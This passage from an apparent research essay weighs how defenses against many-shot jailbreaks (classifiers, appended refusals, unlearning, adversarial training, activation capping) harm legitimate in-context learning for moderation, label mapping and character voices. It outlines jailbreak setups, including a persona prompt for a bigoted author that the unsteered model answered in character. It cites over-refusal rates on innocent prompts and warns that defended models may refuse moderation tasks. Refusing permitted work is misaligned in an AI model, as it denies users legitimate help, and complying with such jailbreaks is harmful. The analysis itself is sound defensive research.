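Halving γ for all tasks quadruples every crossover, so the honest user and the attacker both need four times as many examples. Steering against a character is worse for the honest user in relative terms. It raises the harmful crossover from 36 to 81, a factor of 2.25, but raises the benign one from 4 to 25, a factor of more than six, because the fixed penalty of 3 is larger relative to the benign behavior's starting value of −2 than to the harmful behavior's −6.

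The row for an unrelated direction relies on the derivation's assumption that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. If the "hostile" direction overlapped with the "pirate" direction, part of the penalty would also apply to the pirate persona. If half of it applied, the crossover would rise from 4 to about 12.

Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to traits that few developers would want to suppress, such as an interest in science or music. The formula predicted the model's answers less well for these traits, with a correlation of 0.87, than for the harmful personas, but steering still changed the answers. Their test with switched sentiment labels is less informative about how much a defense would harm ordinary learning from examples, because they steered along a direction built from that task rather than steering against a bad character.

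### Filters and moderation

A filter that drops examples at random should do little harm to ordinary learning. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that when prompts contain hundreds or thousands of examples, choosing them at random works about as well as other selection methods, which suggests that few individual examples matter much.

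A harm filter can delete most of the examples with one label and leave those with another label untouched. Suppose a moderator supplies ten abusive posts marked "remove" and ten harmless ones marked "keep", and the filter deletes nine of the abusive posts. The prompt then has one "remove" example and ten "keep" examples, which will probably teach the model to keep everything.

The lost examples are probably also the ones that help the model most. Zou and colleagues found that, on classification tasks, removing the 10% of examples most similar to the test question hurt performance more than removing the 10% least similar. The pattern held when they replaced the removed examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so a shortage of labels doesn't fully explain it. When the post to be judged is abusive, the filter is likely to delete the most similar examples because they are probably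 abusive too.

The threat to moderation therefore comes from what the examples contain, whichever account of the attack is right. A developer could reduce this threat by having the filter judge the assistant's answers separately from the user's text, because the answers are harmful in an attack with misuse requests but are only "remove" and "keep" in a moderation prompt.

Anthropic's latest exchange classifiers flagged a low share of real traffic, but they could still cause a serious problem for moderators, who probably make up too small a share of users to change that figure much.

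The closest published measurement comes from *ICLShield* (2025), which studies a different attack, in-context backdoors, where an attacker tampers with some of the examples so that the model gives a wrong answer when a certain cue appears. The paper rightly reports accuracy on clean inputs alongside attack success. One cleaning method it covers, translating text into another language and back, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.4% to 96.9% on the sentiment of film reviews and from 89.5% to 88.9% on news topics. These losses are small, but a model can label film reviews without any examples, so the test is weak evidence about learning arbitrary categories.

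### Refusals added to the prompt

Added refusals leave the user's examples in place but compete with them. SafeEnd, which puts one fixed refusal after every request, lowered average scores on general tests by only about 0.3 points. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a larger loss from a similar method, used against instructions that an attacker hides in a text such as an email. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, protective examples in the system prompt reduced attack success by 10%. Placing them after the email reduced it by 40% to 80%, but the quality score for harmless answers fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and then 0.12. In another of the paper's comparisons, the score hardly changed (0.287 without examples and 0.283 with them), so the loss seems to depend heavily on the setup.

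With SafeEnd, a moderator's prompt would contain fifty labeled posts, a new post to label, and then an exchange in which the assistant refuses. If the new post is abusive, the model might refuse again instead of labeling it. A translator's prompt would end the same way, but an ordinary French sentence gives the model no reason to refuse.

This is a guess about moderation, because Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd for excessive refusals on innocent prompts without labeled examples. The guess would be easy to check.

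### Training and arbitrary mappings

After Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama on many-shot attacks, it did as well as the original model on their parity task, labeling ones and zeros as "odds" and "evens". This is the one direct measurement of learning from examples, and it goes against the expected pattern, since the training might have weakened learned rules in general. The test could have detected a loss, because in early trials performance improved with more examples, up to a point.

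This result may not extend to the bank's numbered categories. The model had practiced on number puzzles during training, and the words "evens" and "odds" hint at the rule, whereas nothing about "17" suggests lost cards.

The layout of the examples could also matter. The training puzzles had all their examples inside one user message, but many API customers write each example as a user turn followed by an assistant turn, which is also the standard layout of the attack. A model that has learned to give less weight to earlier assistant turns when they are bad might also give less weight to harmless ones, and the parity result doesn't rule this out for other tasks.

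Other training methods have done more damage to ordinary use. Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd with MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model to resist attacks over several turns. MUSE raised Llama's refusal rate on the innocent questions in XSTest from 9% to 28%. MTSA lowered Qwen's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 42.0 to 36.5. Both methods also lowered scores on two long-context benchmarks. On one of them, Loong, Llama's score fell from 28.4 to 25.8 with MTSA and to 26.6 with MUSE. These benchmarks combine several kinds of long-context work into one score, so it isn't clear whether the models became worse at learning from examples.

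Training on attacks may also make a model worse at imitating voices and characters, a cost expected from persona defenses. Llama learned to reply politely after as many as 65 insults, so a comedy writer who supplies twenty lines for a rude waiter might get a polite line back. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test this. They did find a change of style after a series of unrelated, friendly exchanges, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the original model's reply more appropriate 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23%. That comparison doesn't show whether the model had become worse at imitation.

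Unlearning is a bigger worry for moderation. After the method that Dang and colleagues studied, a model asked to catch posts about growing pathogens would have to classify text that it can no longer represent properly. Safe Unlearning should do less damage, because it targets harmful answers, and the label "remove" isn't one. But it also made Llama refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous more often, and moderation prompts are full of dangerous-sounding text.

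### Steering and the novelist

The evidence for the other half of the pattern, that persona defenses could make it harder for a model to adopt a voice, is better but still indirect. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a specific authorial voice tend to move a model away from its default persona. For Qwen, the roles least like the default assistant included poet, pirate and comedian. Activation capping would pull the model back toward the assistant in any of these voices or roles if its activations fell below the threshold, whether or not the persona was harmful.

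In one prompt from an earlier test, Lu and colleagues told Llama to be an author who advocates the subjugation of women, and asked how to design institutions around women's supposed limitations. Without steering, the model answered in character. When the researchers steered it toward the assistant, it suggested education and training programs. They reasonably counted this as a success against a jailbreak, but a novelist writing a bigoted character would consider it a failure because the model no longer played the character.

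Capping may be gentler than this suggests. In the conversation where a jailbreak told Qwen to be an information broker, the capped model was still willing to take on the role, but it refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives. The shop may only need a pirate character that refuses harmful requests. But this was one conversation, and the role came from an instruction, not from examples. A user who conveys a voice through examples may want something subtler, such as a rhythm or a kind of joke, and Lu and colleagues didn't report a role-play score after capping.

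Persona defenses could also affect the other three uses. When Ackerman and Panickssery steered Llama strongly enough to stop the attack, they also disrupted its normal use of context. The vectors they steered with didn't represent a character, so capping might avoid this problem. However, none of the four benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used was designed to measure learning from many examples.

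Subtracting a task vector would be the most direct test of the expected harm to learning arbitrary mappings. Disabling the attention heads that carry the task could do wider damage, because the same few heads carry many tasks. Nobody appears to have tried either method as a defense against many-shot jailbreaks and then measured the damage.

### What the published tests can detect

The table compares the main defenses. The middle column is an inference from how each one works.

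| Defense | Use most at risk | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifiers | Moderating text about weapons | Share of real traffic flagged |
| SafeEnd | Moderation | Five general tests, two long-context tests, refusals |
| Safe Unlearning | Moderation | Answers to related harmless questions, refusals |
| Training on many-shot attacks | Voices, perhaps arbitrary mappings | Parity with 1–64 examples, conversation, refusals |
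| Activation capping | Voices | Instruction following, knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence |
| Preventative steering | Voices that resemble the suppressed trait | General knowledge, facts learned during training |

General tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are poor at detecting damage to many-shot learning. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K was 94.5% with 8 examples and 95.1% with 400. A defense that made the model ignore 392 of the 400 examples would therefore lower accuracy by about 0.6 points, which most researchers would report as no loss.

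On another mathematics test, MATH500, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.3% with the longer prompt. Here a defense that blocked most of the examples could even appear to improve the model. (The test used only 100 problems, so the fall might be chance.)

Honda and colleagues did find eight reasoning tasks where the examples matter, all from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. They chose these eight because no other task they tried gained more than one point from a long prompt. GPT-4.1 averaged 87.1% on them with 8 examples and 91.0% with 100 or 150.

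They also tested a workaround that might help users of a defended model. GPT-4.1 read all the examples once and wrote a short "cheat sheet" of what it had learned. With the cheat sheet and two examples, it scored 90.0% using about a twentieth of the text. If a defense weakened the effect of examples, a bank could write out what its category numbers mean. The method worked less well on a task where the model sometimes had to set common sense aside and answer "ambiguous". A cheat sheet for a novelist's voice would be even harder to write.

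Several newer test sets would be more informative than the general ones:

- *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses three classification sets with numbers as labels, so the model can work out what they mean only from the examples. This is almost the bank's problem.
- *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) covers both classification and reasoning, with free-form answers.
- *MachineLearningLM* (2025) measures accuracy with 8 to 1,024 examples. Its specially trained model gained over 15% between 8 and 512, but GPT-5-mini gained only about 4.7% and o3-mini about 1.8%.

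Zou and colleagues' benchmark, ManyICLBench, is slightly older but broader, with 16 tasks and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Nobody appears to have published results for a many-shot jailbreak defense on any of these benchmarks. They also don't cover all four uses, since they mostly test classification and reasoning, with little on moderation or imitating a character.

### What an adequate test would look like

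A researcher could test one model with and without a defense and plot its performance on each of the four uses against the number of examples, say 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The bank's categories should be numbered at random. The moderation set should contain equal numbers of abusive and harmless posts. The voices should include a pleasant one and an unpleasant one, and judges should compare the output to unseen lines by the same character.

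The defended and undefended models need the same examples in the same order, because even an undefended model's accuracy doesn't always rise with more examples. In *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B traced simple programs step by step. On short traces, its accuracy rose from 49.1% with 2 examples to 75.5% with 32, but on long ones it peaked at 46.6% with 16 and fell to 39.9% with 32. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a sharper fall, from 68.1% to 26.5%, when retrieved examples replaced random ones. Cutting the retrieved examples to the same total length as the random ones restored the accuracy. A researcher who compared a defended model at 64 examples with an undefended one at 16 could easily blame the defense for a problem with long prompts.

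Evaluations should count refusals and badly formatted answers separately from wrong ones. If a moderation model refuses to classify an abusive post, it may still be able to recognize abuse, and the developer might fix the problem with an instruction. If it confidently answers "keep", the defense has interfered with the classification itself. Honda and colleagues found more formatting errors with long prompts even without a defense, so formatting errors need a baseline too.

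The test would also need to be fairly large. Zou and colleagues used at most 200 questions per task. At around 90% accuracy, the difference between two independent sets of 200 answers has a standard error of 3 points, so a loss of 4 points could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 900 questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions and the researcher compares their answers question by question.

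How the loss changes with the number of examples would help identify its cause. If the defended model does worse with few examples but catches up with more, the defense has probably lowered the prior for that use, and the user can compensate by adding examples. If it also learns more slowly as examples accumulate, the defense has probably reduced γ. Running the harmful attack at the same prompt lengths would show whether the attacker's examples had lost more of their effect than the honest user's.
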